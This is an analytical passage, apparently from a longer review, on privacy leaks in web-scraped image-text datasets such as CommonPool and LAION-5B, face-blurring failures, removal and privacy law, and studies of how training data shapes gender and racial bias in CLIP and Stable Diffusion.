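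But their measure reflects model quality as well as bias. Its 26 tests include whether a model associates pleasant things more with flowers than with insects, and more with musical instruments than with weapons. More accurate models usually show these harmless associations more strongly, so DFN's figure could be high partly because its models are good. Separate figures for the tests of race, gender and age would be more informative. CC12M's low baseline could result from its builders replacing people's names with the word "person", rather than from filtering.

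Removing near-duplicates is also a kind of selection. OpenAI deleted almost a quarter of DALL-E 2's training data this way, and human judges slightly preferred the pictures from a model trained on the smaller set. A group whose pictures appear in many similar copies would lose more of them than other groups, but OpenAI gives no figures on this. A curator who wants to protect small groups could consider them when deciding which copy to keep.

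Some newer methods let the model being trained choose its own data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns that such a model tends to pick examples that confirm what it has already learned, and mixes in other data to counteract this. It also suggests filtering some groups less strictly than others. A dataset builder could apply this to languages by keeping the best 30 percent of captions in each language instead of the best 30 percent overall. This would preserve the original mix of languages, but an English-trained CLIP can't score captions accurately in a language such as Thai, so its top 30 percent might be little better than a random choice. The builder would first need a model that works well in that language.

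## Personal documents, faces and private photographs

CommonPool's filters detect explicit images, toxic captions and copies of test pictures, so a passport scan with a harmless caption passes all of them. Gadre and colleagues wrote in the documentation that the dataset very probably contained sensitive data. They protected the people pictured mainly by using software to blur faces. In 2025, Hong and colleagues examined how much personal information remained.

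### Searching captions and images

The researchers downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool, which has 12.8 million image-text pairs. It is a random thousandth of the full dataset, so each item they found represents about a thousand there.

Hong and colleagues used character-recognition software to extract text from the images, then ran a Microsoft tool called Presidio on this text and on the captions. Presidio looks for names and for patterns such as the digits of a credit card number. It flagged names in 1.3 million captions and in the text of 3.3 million images, along with thousands of possible identity and account numbers. Many of these were false alarms, often random strings of digits. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to find candidate documents, and counted one only after someone had looked at it.

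CommonPool included images of credit cards with names and security codes, American driver's licences, Social Security numbers, passports from various countries, and birth certificates. Some of this information was already public. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and American states often make such records public. One Social Security number was in a military document that someone had posted on a social media account under the name shown in the document. CommonPool's copy came from a different website, so deleting the original post would not have removed it.

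Another 142 pairs linked a full name to a person's sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity. Many came from news articles, including one for which a high school student had given an interview and supplied the photograph. Agreeing to appear in a news article is different from agreeing to appear in training data. Details in the published descriptions of such cases have been changed so that nobody can use them to find the people involved.

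### The estimate of 136,000 résumés

Hong and colleagues searched the text in the images for terms such as "resume" and "curriculum vitae" and found 3,634 images they could still download. After they removed illegible documents, obvious fakes and pictures of other things, 805 résumés remained. They then looked for each person online and confirmed 168 matches, each based on a LinkedIn profile or similar page that shared at least three details with the résumé, such as a middle name, an employer and a graduation year.

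The standard error of a small count like this is roughly its square root, here 13. They used an interval of about 2.5 standard errors on either side, wider than the usual 1.96, because they were making several estimates at once:

$$168\pm 2.5\times\sqrt{168}\approx 168\pm 32$$

Multiplied by a thousand, this gives 136,000 to 200,000 résumés in the full dataset. The widely quoted "at least 136,000" is the lower end.

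That number is a count of images, although the paper's legal analysis treats it as a count of people. Twenty of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the number of people is probably somewhat lower. But the test for a real person was strict, and the other 637 documents may include many from real people without a public profile. If all 637 belonged to real people, the total would be about 805,000. The search also used mainly English terms.

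People usually write résumés for strangers to read, so they meant to share some of this information. But the résumés also contained home addresses, disability status, children's dates of birth and contact details for referees, who may not have known that the résumé was online. Nearly two thirds of the confirmed résumés came from image servers run by Bing and Pinterest, which often hold copies of pictures from other sites.

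### Locations stored in image files

Cameras and phones can store the time, place and owner's name in a photograph's file, in fields called Exif tags. CommonPool's download tool extracts these tags and saves them with the image. About 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. Hong and colleagues re-examined 5,000 of them and found precise coordinates in 28.6 percent. About 6 percent of those with coordinates also had a full name in their tags.

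They did not scale this up, but the same method gives about 29 million images with precise coordinates in the full dataset, roughly 1.7 million of which also have a name. The name is often the photographer's, and many of the coordinates must belong to tourist sights and other public places. But pictures taken at home carry the same kind of location tag, and blurring a face does not remove it.

### How the face blurring works

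Gadre and colleagues ran SCRFD, a free face detector, on every image. It draws a box around each face it finds and gives the box a confidence score. The team kept boxes that scored at least 0.3 and published their positions in CommonPool's table. The download tool fetches each original picture from its website and blurs the area inside the boxes.

The blurring is optional because CommonPool contains links to the original pictures on the web rather than copies, and a user can change a setting to keep the faces sharp. Doing so has little benefit for a model that classifies pictures. In one test, accuracy on ImageNet was 28.7 percent without blurring and 28.2 percent with it. A company building an image generator has more reason to turn blurring off, because a model trained on blurred faces will not learn to draw recognisable ones.

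The published boxes also show where the faces are, so anyone who wants to collect faces can cut them out instead of blurring them. SCRFD marked at least one face in about a quarter of the images that Hong and colleagues checked, which would be about 3 billion in the full dataset. Face collectors could already run the free detector themselves, but the boxes save them from having to run it on 12.8 billion images. The DataComp group could have avoided this by having the download tool detect faces itself, though this would have required more computation from every user.

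### How many faces the detector misses

Gadre and colleagues tested the detector on 3,293 random images. They counted an image as a success only if the detector had found every clearly visible face in it. They report a precision of 75.87 percent, a recall of 90.53 percent and an accuracy of 93.87 percent, which together correspond to 478 successes, 50 images with a missed face and 152 false alarms:

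$$\text{precision}=\frac{478}{478+152}=75.87\%\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{478}{478+50}=90.53\%$$

Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition, scored higher on both measures, at 86.09 and 93.75 percent. The low precision of the curators' detector matters little for privacy, since a false alarm only blurs something that isn't a face, but the faces it missed matter much more. Fifty in 3,293 is 1.5 percent, which would be about 190 million images in CommonPool, with a plausible range of 140 to 250 million. The curators' own test therefore implied a very large number of unblurred faces, though they described the detector's performance as strong.

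Hong and colleagues measured the problem differently. They ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images and found 1,445 in which it detected a face and SCRFD had detected none. When they looked at these images, 854 showed real people, 357 showed drawings and 234 showed no face. The estimate for the full dataset is then

$$\frac{854}{100{,}000}\times 12.8\text{ billion}\approx 109\text{ million}$$

Their interval runs from 100 to 119 million. This estimate is a minimum, because it leaves out faces that both programs missed and images in which SCRFD found some faces but not others. It also includes many faces that nobody could recognise, since most were smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20). The 190 million from the curators' test includes only images with clearly visible faces, so it may be more worrying, although it comes from a much smaller sample.

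One reason for the misses is that the curators shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels before detection, to save computation. A face 40 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image shrinks to about 18 pixels. The missed faces were also darker on average and looked younger. The darkness could come from poor lighting or from skin tone, which the comparison doesn't separate. Gadre and colleagues had checked for bias with FairFace, a collection of face photographs labelled by race, gender and age, and the detector found the central face in every picture. But faces are much easier to find in such photographs than in the background of a street scene.

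A missed face is most serious when the image or its caption also identifies the person. Of the 854 images, 52 included a name and 48 showed a child under 13. Scaled up, each group would contain between 6 and 7 million images, although the counts are so small that the true numbers could easily be a quarter higher or lower. Blurring gives little protection anyway if the caption identifies the person.

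### Medical photographs in LAION-5B

In September 2022, an artist who uses the name Lapine used the website Have I Been Trained to search LAION-5B for pictures of herself. According to The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample of a larger issue*, she found two photographs of her face that a doctor had taken in 2013. She had signed a form that allowed their use only in her medical file. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine believes that someone stole the pictures afterwards and put them online.

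Scientific American's *Your Personal Information Is Probably Being Used to Train Generative AI Models* reports that the dataset also contained medical photographs of thousands of other people. Some of these may have come from journals or teaching sites with the patient's permission, but it is hard to determine permission from a link and a caption.

LAION stated on its privacy page that it would process a removal request only if the image was linked to identifying data such as a name, phone number or address. Lapine's photographs had no such data, so The Decoder thought a request would probably fail. The rule makes little sense for a photograph of a face, which can identify someone without any text, though it makes some sense for captions, where a name connects the entry to a person.

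### Photographs of children in Brazil and Australia

The advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of identifiable Brazilian children in LAION-5B. One showed a two-year-old girl touching her newborn sister's fingers. The caption and file gave both girls' names and the exact location of the hospital. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 photographs, of Australian children, including two boys aged three and four whose caption gave their full names and their preschool in Perth. Many of the photographs came from family blogs or school websites and did not turn up in ordinary web searches.

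One picture in the dataset, of two boys, came from an "unlisted" YouTube video, which the uploader had limited to people with the link. The Australian photographs also included children from several Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples. Many of these communities restrict the reproduction of pictures of people who have died, a restriction they cannot enforce once a picture is in a training set.

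Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 entries for each country, less than 0.0001 percent of the dataset. It rightly calls its counts an undercount, but they can't be used to estimate the total. If the Brazilian sample had been random, LAION-5B would contain at least 170 million such photographs of Brazilian children. That is implausible, so the researchers must have searched where they expected to find them.

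LAION confirmed that the photographs were in the dataset and promised to remove them. In August 2024, LAION reported that it had received 399 links and removed every match, although it could confirm private information in only some of them. Human Rights Watch confirmed the removal in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) and reported 362 children in Australia and 358 in Brazil. These figures need not conflict with the number of links, because one photograph can show several children or have several links. The number of entries that contained private information remains in dispute, and neither side could publish the list without exposing the children again.

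Human Rights Watch also said that models trained on LAION-5B can produce identical copies of their training data, including such photographs, but LAION disputed this. Research cited by Hong and colleagues partly supports Human Rights Watch's claim. When researchers gave Stable Diffusion and Imagen particular captions from the training data, the models produced near-copies of the original images. This works only for some captions, so the risk for any one child's photograph is probably low but not zero.

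### Why removal is hard

People can ask for a picture's removal only if they know it is in the dataset. LAION's public search page, now offline, let anyone check, but it also let strangers search for other people's pictures. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, works with Spawning, a company whose tool lets people search for their data and opt out. Someone who has never heard of CommonPool will not use the tool, and a parent may not know that their child's school posted a photograph online.

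LAION advised Human Rights Watch to have families take the pictures off the web. If a dataset contains only links, deleting a picture at its source stops all future downloads from that address, for LAION-5B and every other dataset that links to it. Removing a row from LAION's table leaves the picture online for the next crawler. But Lapine could not ask her doctor, who had died, to delete her photographs, and the person with the Social Security number would have had to find the second website. The advice also leaves the work to the people who know least about where the copies are.

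When an image is deleted, its caption stays in the table, including any name in it. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, 21.4 percent of the images were unavailable, and 19 percent of those failures were because the website refused access. One site that supplied 0.4 percent of CommonPool, or about 50 million pairs, now shows a login page. The captions from these sites are still public, and people who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have the pictures.

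Website owners can also publish a robots.txt file listing what crawlers should not copy. Common Crawl follows these instructions, but CommonPool uses Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to block AI crawlers only later. The tool that downloads the images does not check the current file. It checks for a separate label on each image, so an owner who has blocked crawlers from the whole site would have to label every picture as well.

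Models already trained on a picture are even harder to correct. Researchers are working on ways to make a model forget particular examples, but the sure way is to retrain it without them. Scientific American reports that this can cost tens of millions of dollars for a large model. Someone who wants a picture removed would also have to find out which models were trained on it, and most developers don't disclose that.

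### Is data on the open web "publicly available"?

Privacy laws differ on whether information loses protection once it is online. This is how Hong and colleagues describe the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two American state laws, as they stood in 2025:

| Law | Who must comply | Personal data on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Organisations in the EU, and some outside it that serve or monitor people there | Protected |
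| California Consumer Privacy Act | For-profit businesses above certain sizes | Exempt if "publicly available" |
| Oregon Consumer Privacy Act | Organisations that handle data on at least 100,000 residents, including many nonprofits since July 2025 | Exempt if "publicly available" |

Under both state laws, information counts as publicly available if it comes from government records or widely distributed media, or if a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made it public. California's exemption for publicly available information does not cover information that someone shared with a restricted audience, or biometric data that a business collected without the person's knowledge.

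Hong and colleagues argue that a dataset like CommonPool cannot meet this standard. A scraper collects whatever it can open, so its operator cannot tell whether a résumé's owner posted it, whether a document was stolen, or whether a photograph was meant for a few relatives. The operator therefore has no reasonable basis for believing that the people concerned made the information public. Hong and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the setting where someone shared it. On this view, a job seeker who shows a résumé to employers has not offered it to AI developers.

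The contrary view is that most pages without a login are public in the ordinary sense, and a business can reasonably assume their owners wanted people to read them. News photographs and public social media posts fit the exemption fairly well, as Hong and colleagues accept. A strict reading of the exemption would also affect search engines, which copy pages without checking who wrote them or for whom. One possible reply is that a search engine sends readers to the original page and eventually drops pages that no longer exist, while the copy in a training set remains.

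The strict reading goes further than the laws clearly do. Hong and colleagues call the exemption's current wording a loophole and propose an amendment to exclude indiscriminately scraped data. The amendment would hardly be needed if the exemption already excluded such data. Their claim that Oregon requires a parent's consent for any use of a young child's data, whatever its source, has the same problem. By their own account, Oregon's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, and their amendment would add an exception for children. Their argument is strongest for stolen documents and medical records, which nobody lawfully made public, and weakest for news photographs. A court would probably have to consider these kinds of data separately instead of ruling on all 12.8 billion pairs together.

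State privacy laws may not apply to the people who built CommonPool. California's covers only businesses, so it would mainly affect companies that train on the dataset.

### The GDPR and the proposed change of 2026

The GDPR has no general exemption for public information, so a face on a blog is still personal data, and anyone who processes it needs a legal basis. For scraped data, this is usually "legitimate interests", which requires weighing the developer's interests against those of the people affected. Hong and colleagues doubt that developers would pass this test, since people who posted pictures years before image generators existed could not have expected this use. Health data and some other sensitive categories have stricter rules. A developer can use such data if the person "manifestly" made it public, but this exception would not cover Lapine's photographs.

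The GDPR applies directly to LAION, which is German. Hong and colleagues say it would also apply to any European organisations that helped to create CommonPool. The dataset's documentation lists several such organisations among its creators' affiliations, including LAION, Graz University of Technology and the Jülich research centre. These organisations could cite the GDPR's allowances for scientific research, but the allowances require safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary. That requirement is difficult to reconcile with a largely unselected copy of the web.

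European governments want to make the legal basis for AI training more secure. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their agreed position on changes to data law. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a new article would state that developers may process personal data to build and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interests, without asking for consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for AI training has been legally disputed. The privacy group noyb objects in its article *AI* that the change would create "massive loopholes".

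White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. Faces and résumés in a dataset would therefore still be protected, and developers would still need to justify using them. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. The two institutions must then agree on a text before the proposal can become law.

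## How much of a model's bias comes from its data

Models trained on LAION's data tend to draw engineers as men, and some of them match photographs of Black men with the word "criminal". The audits found similar patterns in the data, which has more pictures of men than of women and more crime words in captions of men and of Black and Middle Eastern people. The models probably learned much of their bias from these patterns. But a model can exaggerate what it learns, and a dataset and a model can resemble each other because both reflect the same culture. Separating these explanations requires experiments that change the data. Such experiments are expensive, so most of the evidence comes from comparing existing models and datasets.

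### Predicting gender bias from captions

Girrbach and colleagues checked whether the gender pictured with a word in LAION-400M predicts the gender that models associate with it. They used words for kinds of people, most of them from a study of online image search that covered 3,488 social categories such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". The rest came from So-B-IT, a list of 405 words that *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced for auditing models like CLIP. The researchers dropped words missing from the dictionary WordNet, which left 3,710.

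To measure the bias in the data, the researchers found all captions with a given word, kept the images that showed only women or only men, and calculated women's share of these images. They left out words that appeared fewer than 100 times in LAION-400M.

CLIP doesn't produce pictures, so they measured how much closer it places a word to pictures of women than to pictures of men:

$$d=\frac{\bar{s}_{\text{women}}-\bar{s}_{\text{men}}}{\sigma}$$

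The two terms in the numerator are the word's average cosine similarity to a set of pictures of women and to a set of pictures of men, and σ is the standard deviation of its similarities to all the pictures in both sets. The score is positive if the word is more similar, on average, to the pictures of women. If "nurse" had an average similarity of 0.24 to the pictures of women and 0.22 to those of men, and the standard deviation were 0.02, the score would be 1. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores comparable across words, because CLIP's similarities vary more for some words than for others.

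For Stable Diffusion, the researchers could count how many generated pictures showed men and how many showed women. They prompted versions 1.1 and 1.4 with "a picture of a sailor" and the equivalent for each of the other words, 3,710 in all. They kept only pictures of exactly one person whom a vision-language model labelled male or female. For each word, they generated pictures with each version until they had 100 usable ones or had made 500 attempts, which gives a total of up to 742,000 usable pictures.

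A straight line fitted the results well. For CLIP, R² was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the pictures of women and men used, and was highest for pictures from LAION-400M itself. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was worse for the So-B-IT words, probably because many of them are adjectives that also describe things other than people.

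### What the fit means

R² compares the errors of the line with the errors of always guessing the average:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(y_i-\hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}$$

Here y<sub>i</sub> is the model's score for word i, ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average score. R² is 1 if every word lies on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average. With an R² of 0.64, the typical error is still 60 percent as large as it would be if we predicted the average for every word (√0.36 = 0.6).

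Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as a linear fit predicting 60 to 70 percent of gender bias. The fit shows a correlation, not that the data causes that share of the bias. Sailors are mostly men, and websites everywhere reflect this, so a model trained on a completely different collection would probably also fit LAION-400M's counts fairly well. Stable Diffusion comes close to such a case. It learned from parts of LAION-5B, which the researchers expected to have similar contents, but its text encoder comes from OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data is unpublished.

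Some of the unexplained 30 to 40 percent may come from indirect links in the data rather than from the model itself. A model could learn to associate pilots with men because cockpits look like machinery and machinery often appears with men, even if the captions that mention pilots were balanced by gender. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points, so nonlinearity explains little of the remainder.

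R² also can't show whether a model exaggerates the bias in its data. If a generator drew women exactly half as often as they appear in the data for every word, so that 60 percent became 30 and 20 became 10, R² would still be 1.

The same test for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appear often enough with people who aren't White. If a group makes up 3 percent of the people with a race label, a word that appears with 100 labeled people will appear with about three from that group, so one person more or less changes that count by a third. Girrbach and colleagues recommend studying race with rebalanced data.

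### Why generators seem to exaggerate

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested directly whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates gender imbalances. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 images for each with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For comparison, they drew 500 training images per occupation at random from those whose captions named it. They then calculated

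$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T is the percentage in the training images. Women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training images and 10 percent of those in the generated ones, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. On average over all occupations and prompts, version 1.4 exaggerated the imbalance by 12.57 points.

But captions and prompts differ in a way that affects the result. The prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5 percent of the captions did, and people mention it more often when it is unexpected. Captions of female mechanics contained a gender word 68 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. Suppose that 20 percent of the mechanics in the training images are women. Their share among the captions without gender words would then be

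$$\frac{0.20\times0.32}{0.20\times0.32+0.80\times0.70}\approx 0.10$$

A generator that had learned the data perfectly would therefore draw women in about 10 percent of its pictures of "a mechanic", half their share of all the mechanics in the data.

Captions and prompts can also differ in meaning. Some captions with "president" referred to heads of companies and clubs, but when prompted with the word, Stable Diffusion generated images of heads of state, often American ones. To reduce such differences, Seshadri and colleagues selected the 500 captions most similar to the prompt for each occupation.

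| Training images used for comparison | Exaggeration, version 1.4 | Exaggeration, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Most similar captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Matching the texts removed about two thirds of the apparent exaggeration. For version 1.4, the remaining exaggeration ranged from 1.11 points for the "face" prompt to 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". The wording of the prompt matters a lot. For example, a portrait of an attorney usually showed a man, while an attorney "at work" usually showed a woman.

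Using the training captions as prompts reduced the average exaggeration to 0.68 points. This is partly because many of those captions state the person's gender, and the generated images matched it 98.4 percent of the time. For captions without gender words, the exaggeration was 2.05 points.

These averages leave out occupations where the imbalance changed direction. For example, they would exclude an occupation if women made up 55 percent of its training images but 20 percent of its generated ones, although users would notice the change. The averages may therefore understate how much generated images differ from the training data.

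Most of the exaggeration still seems to come from the data, specifically from how people write captions rather than how many women the images show. The cause makes no difference to someone who types "an engineer" and gets nine men out of ten, but it matters to dataset builders because adding pictures of female engineers will help less if their captions all say "female engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble the prompts people use. The machine-written captions in newer datasets might also help, if they mention gender equally often for women and men.

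An earlier study by Friedrich and colleagues, *Fair Diffusion* (2023), also found that Stable Diffusion exaggerated imbalances in LAION-5B. According to Seshadri and colleagues, the study selected training images by their similarity to the prompt, not by whether their captions named the occupation. This avoids some problems with captions, but a similarity measure that associates engineers with men will tend to select pictures of men when the prompt asks for an engineer. The study mainly aimed to correct the generator's bias and did not examine how differences between captions and prompts affect the measurement.

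### Do larger datasets make models more biased?

LAION-2B-en has a higher rate of hateful captions than LAION-400M, so models trained on it might be more biased. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues compared a model trained on each dataset and found that the average score for "criminal" on photographs of Black men was 0.22 for the LAION-400M model and 0.65 for the LAION-2B-en model. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (2024), Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues repeated the test with models of several sizes.

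The test used 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database, all showing people in the same grey T-shirt with a neutral expression. Each model had to choose one of eight labels for each portrait: "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". Three model designs had versions trained on each dataset, LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 each have about 150 million parameters, and ViT-L/14 has 428 million. The table shows the percentage of portraits that each design labelled "criminal", first when trained on LAION-400M and then when trained on LAION-2B-en.

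| Group | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99 → 80 | 89 → 49 | 12 → 77 |
| Latino men | 98 → 51 | 84 → 38 | 2 → 71 |
| White men | 89 → 33 | 63 → 27 | 8 → 61 |
| Asian men | 89 → 10 | 42 → 10 | 0 → 29 |
| Black women | 81 → 8 | 44 → 33 | 21 → 41 |

The larger dataset made the two smaller models less likely to choose "criminal" for all five groups, but it made the large model more likely to choose it. The abstract says the large model's rate increased by 65 percent for Black men and 69 percent for Latino men, but these figures are percentage points. For Latino men, the rate rose from about 1 in 52 to 37 in 52.

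In the large model, the larger dataset mostly replaced one insulting label with another for Black and Latino men. A breakdown of all eight labels shows that for Black men, "criminal" rose by 63 points while "suspicious person" fell by 65, and "human being" barely changed. For Latino men, "criminal" rose by 69 points and "suspicious person" fell by 75. The deterioration was clearer for women. With the larger dataset, the large model chose "human being" less often for White women (by 56 points), Latina women (41) and Black women (15), while both smaller models chose it more often for every group.

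Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that other labels, a different sentence template or a synonym for "human being" could reverse the results, but they still attribute the harm directly to dataset scaling. The evidence is too weak for that, because the direction of the effect depends on the model, and the models also differed in batch size and length of training. All three models, trained on either dataset, labelled Black and Latino men "criminal" more often than White and Asian men, except that the large model trained on LAION-400M chose the label more often for White men than for Latino men.

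Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, also varied the source of the data. They compared OpenAI's CLIP with OpenCLIP models trained on the two LAION datasets, using a small and a large version of each model. They tested the models on about 11,000 face portraits from FairFace and 4,934 pictures of people in everyday settings. For each pair of groups, they measured skew, which is the difference between the rates at which a model gave the two groups a label, divided by the lower rate. For example, if a model labels 12 percent of Black men and 8 percent of White men as criminals, the skew is 0.5.

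When OpenCLIP's training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion pairs, the skew rose in 14 of the 24 comparisons that the paper's table allows and fell in 10, which is close to what a coin toss would give. The comparisons cover two model sizes, two sets of pictures and six measures of gender and racial bias. The table therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that all its bias measures got worse with the larger dataset.

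The paper also contradicts itself about how the data source affects gender bias. The abstract says that replacing OpenAI's data with LAION's improved gender fairness, but the results section says that OpenCLIP, which was trained on LAION's data, was more gender-biased. The table supports the second statement, because gender skew was higher with LAION-400M in 8 of 12 comparisons.

A high skew can also make a small difference look large. On FairFace, the large OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B-en had a gender skew of 2.65 for crime labels, compared with 0.23 for OpenAI's large model. But OpenAI's model gave such labels to far more of the portraits, 13 percent compared with OpenCLIP's 3 percent. Assuming equal numbers of women and men, the rates for the two genders were about 1.3 and 4.7 percent for OpenCLIP, a gap of 3.4 points, and 11.7 and 14.3 percent for OpenAI's model, a gap of about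 2.7 points.

The 3 percent rate is also far below the rates for the same type of model on the Chicago portraits, where it labelled 77 percent of Black men "criminal". The photographs differ, but the choice of labels probably explains more of the gap. Neither figure predicts how often the model would make this mistake in a real application.

### More data and fewer mistakes

Other evidence suggests that larger datasets can help with a different kind of bias. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 public models on tasks with misleading clues. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where a model that associates blond hair with women will fail on blond men. Another was to tell city cars from country cars when the background and a nearby object could both point to the wrong answer.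 They scored each model by its accuracy on the subgroup where it did worst.

Models trained on larger datasets generally did better. The correlation between dataset size and the score was 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars, while the correlation between parameter count and the score was 0.48 for hair and 0.05 for cars. Among models that differed only in parameter count, larger ones were 2.6 points more accurate on ImageNet but 0.6 points worse on the hardest hair subgroup and 4.2 points worse on the hardest car subgroup.

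Data quality also seemed to matter. Models trained on the filtered dataset DFNDR-2B averaged 78.7 percent on the hardest car subgroup, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute this gap to curation alone, but the models in the two groups can differ in design, and DFNDR's builders enriched the data as well as selecting image-text pairs.

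The ranking of datasets depends on what a test measures. Models trained on DFN-5B, a related filtered dataset, scored best on blond men, the hardest hair subgroup, but DFN models did worst on the bias measure of Ghate and colleagues. Both results can be true because a model can recognise blond men reliably and still associate men with crime.

In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied the habit of judging someone's character from their face, such as deciding that a stranger looks trustworthy. CLIP models trained on larger datasets reproduced subtler versions of these judgements, and the overall pattern was more like that of humans. More data may therefore give a model a more accurate picture of both the world and people's prejudices.

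### Rebalancing the training data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data by training over 150 CLIP models, changing the balance of the data while keeping the rest of the training the same. Comparisons between published models can't do this, because the models usually differ in other ways too. The training data were image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's private web collection. Each model processed one billion pairs, and the team trained three models for each setting, each from a different random starting point.

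The algorithm selects examples so that women and men appear equally often and gender is unrelated to occupation in both images and captions. This removed about 10 percent of the examples. A second version also made gender unrelated to a list of objects, such as computers and briefcases, that could serve as indirect clues to an occupation.

They measured two kinds of bias in the trained models. One was a general tendency to match pictures more strongly with "man" than with "woman", tested on 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which have nothing to do with gender. The other was the average difference in how strongly the models matched pictures of women and pictures of men with occupations.

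Balancing the data reduced both, which is direct evidence that the composition of the data causes part of the bias. Training on a larger amount of unbalanced data did not reduce the general preference for "man", and longer training strengthened the link between gender and occupation. The effect of longer training is another reason for caution about the LAION comparison, because the names of the published models indicate that those trained on LAION-2B-en saw over 30 billion pairs during training, compared with about 13 billion for those trained on LAION-400M.

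The two biases also responded differently to the order of the training data. The general preference depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only a tenth of the training, so a developer could correct it in an existing model with a short period of extra training on balanced data. The link with occupations changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last, so a short correction at the end does much less.

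Removing indirect clues reduced the general preference but increased the occupational bias. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think the algorithm could not satisfy all the requirements at once, so adding objects to the list left more of the link between gender and occupation.

Balancing the data made models better at classifying pictures but worse at matching them with captions. With a newer model design and better-filtered data, balancing no longer hurt caption matching. The correct caption was among the model's top five choices 87 percent of the time instead of 86, and accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77 to 77.5 percent.

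Some bias remained in the balanced models, and Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing is not enough to make a model's behaviour fair. The remaining bias could still come from the data, because automatic labels for gender and occupation contain errors and no list of indirect clues can be complete. The experiment shows that changing the data changes the bias, but not how much bias would remain if the data were perfectly balanced.

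Removing duplicates can shift a model's bias too. *FairDeDup* (2024) compares models trained on all of LAION-400M with models trained on a version without near-duplicates. Removing them with a standard method strengthened some biases and weakened others. A modified method that takes fairness into account did better than the standard one in nearly all cases, without making the models less accurate.

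### Removing individual images

Another approach is to ask what a generator would have produced without a particular training image. Retraining the model without that image would answer this, but doing so for millions of images would take far too much computation. In August 2026, WebWire's *When AI art has no author* described a method by Zheng Dai and David Gifford at MIT that needs no retraining. They built image generators from many small components, each trained on a different part of the data. To remove an image's influence, they switched off every component trained on it. The result is exact for this type of generator because none of the remaining components were trained on the image.

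They trained 24 of these generators on datasets of 256 to more than 160,000 images. For each generated picture, they measured the largest change that removing any one piece of the training data could cause. This change shrank as the datasets grew, following a power law:

$$r(n)\approx C\,n^{-a}$$

Here n is the number of training images, r is the largest change, and C and a are positive constants. Each doubling of the dataset therefore reduces r by the same factor. With enough data, removing a single image, everything by one artist or every photograph of one person often made no difference to a generated picture. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) shows an example in which Dai and Gifford left out the work of each of 744 artists in turn.

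The unusual design could have produced the result, since each image affects only some of the components. To check this, the researchers trained 1,282 separate models on small datasets, leaving out different data each time, and found the same decline. They also found it when they removed a fixed fraction of the data instead of a single item. But even their largest dataset was roughly 1/14,000 the size of LAION-2B-en, so applying the result to Stable Diffusion requires a large extrapolation.

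Dai argues that if removing an image changes nothing, it makes little sense to attribute the output to that image. This is reasonable for one image, but the data as a whole can still influence the output. Millions of photographs of male engineers can make a generator draw engineers as men, even if removing any one of them would change nothing. The finding is therefore compatible with the rebalancing experiments, which changed the data as a whole.

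Duplicates also make it harder to trace a model's output to particular training images. If a dataset contains the same photograph under five addresses, removing one copy may not change the output, even if the model has memorised the picture, because four copies remain. Still, Stable Diffusion can produce near-copies of some training images, so at least some of its output can be traced to them.

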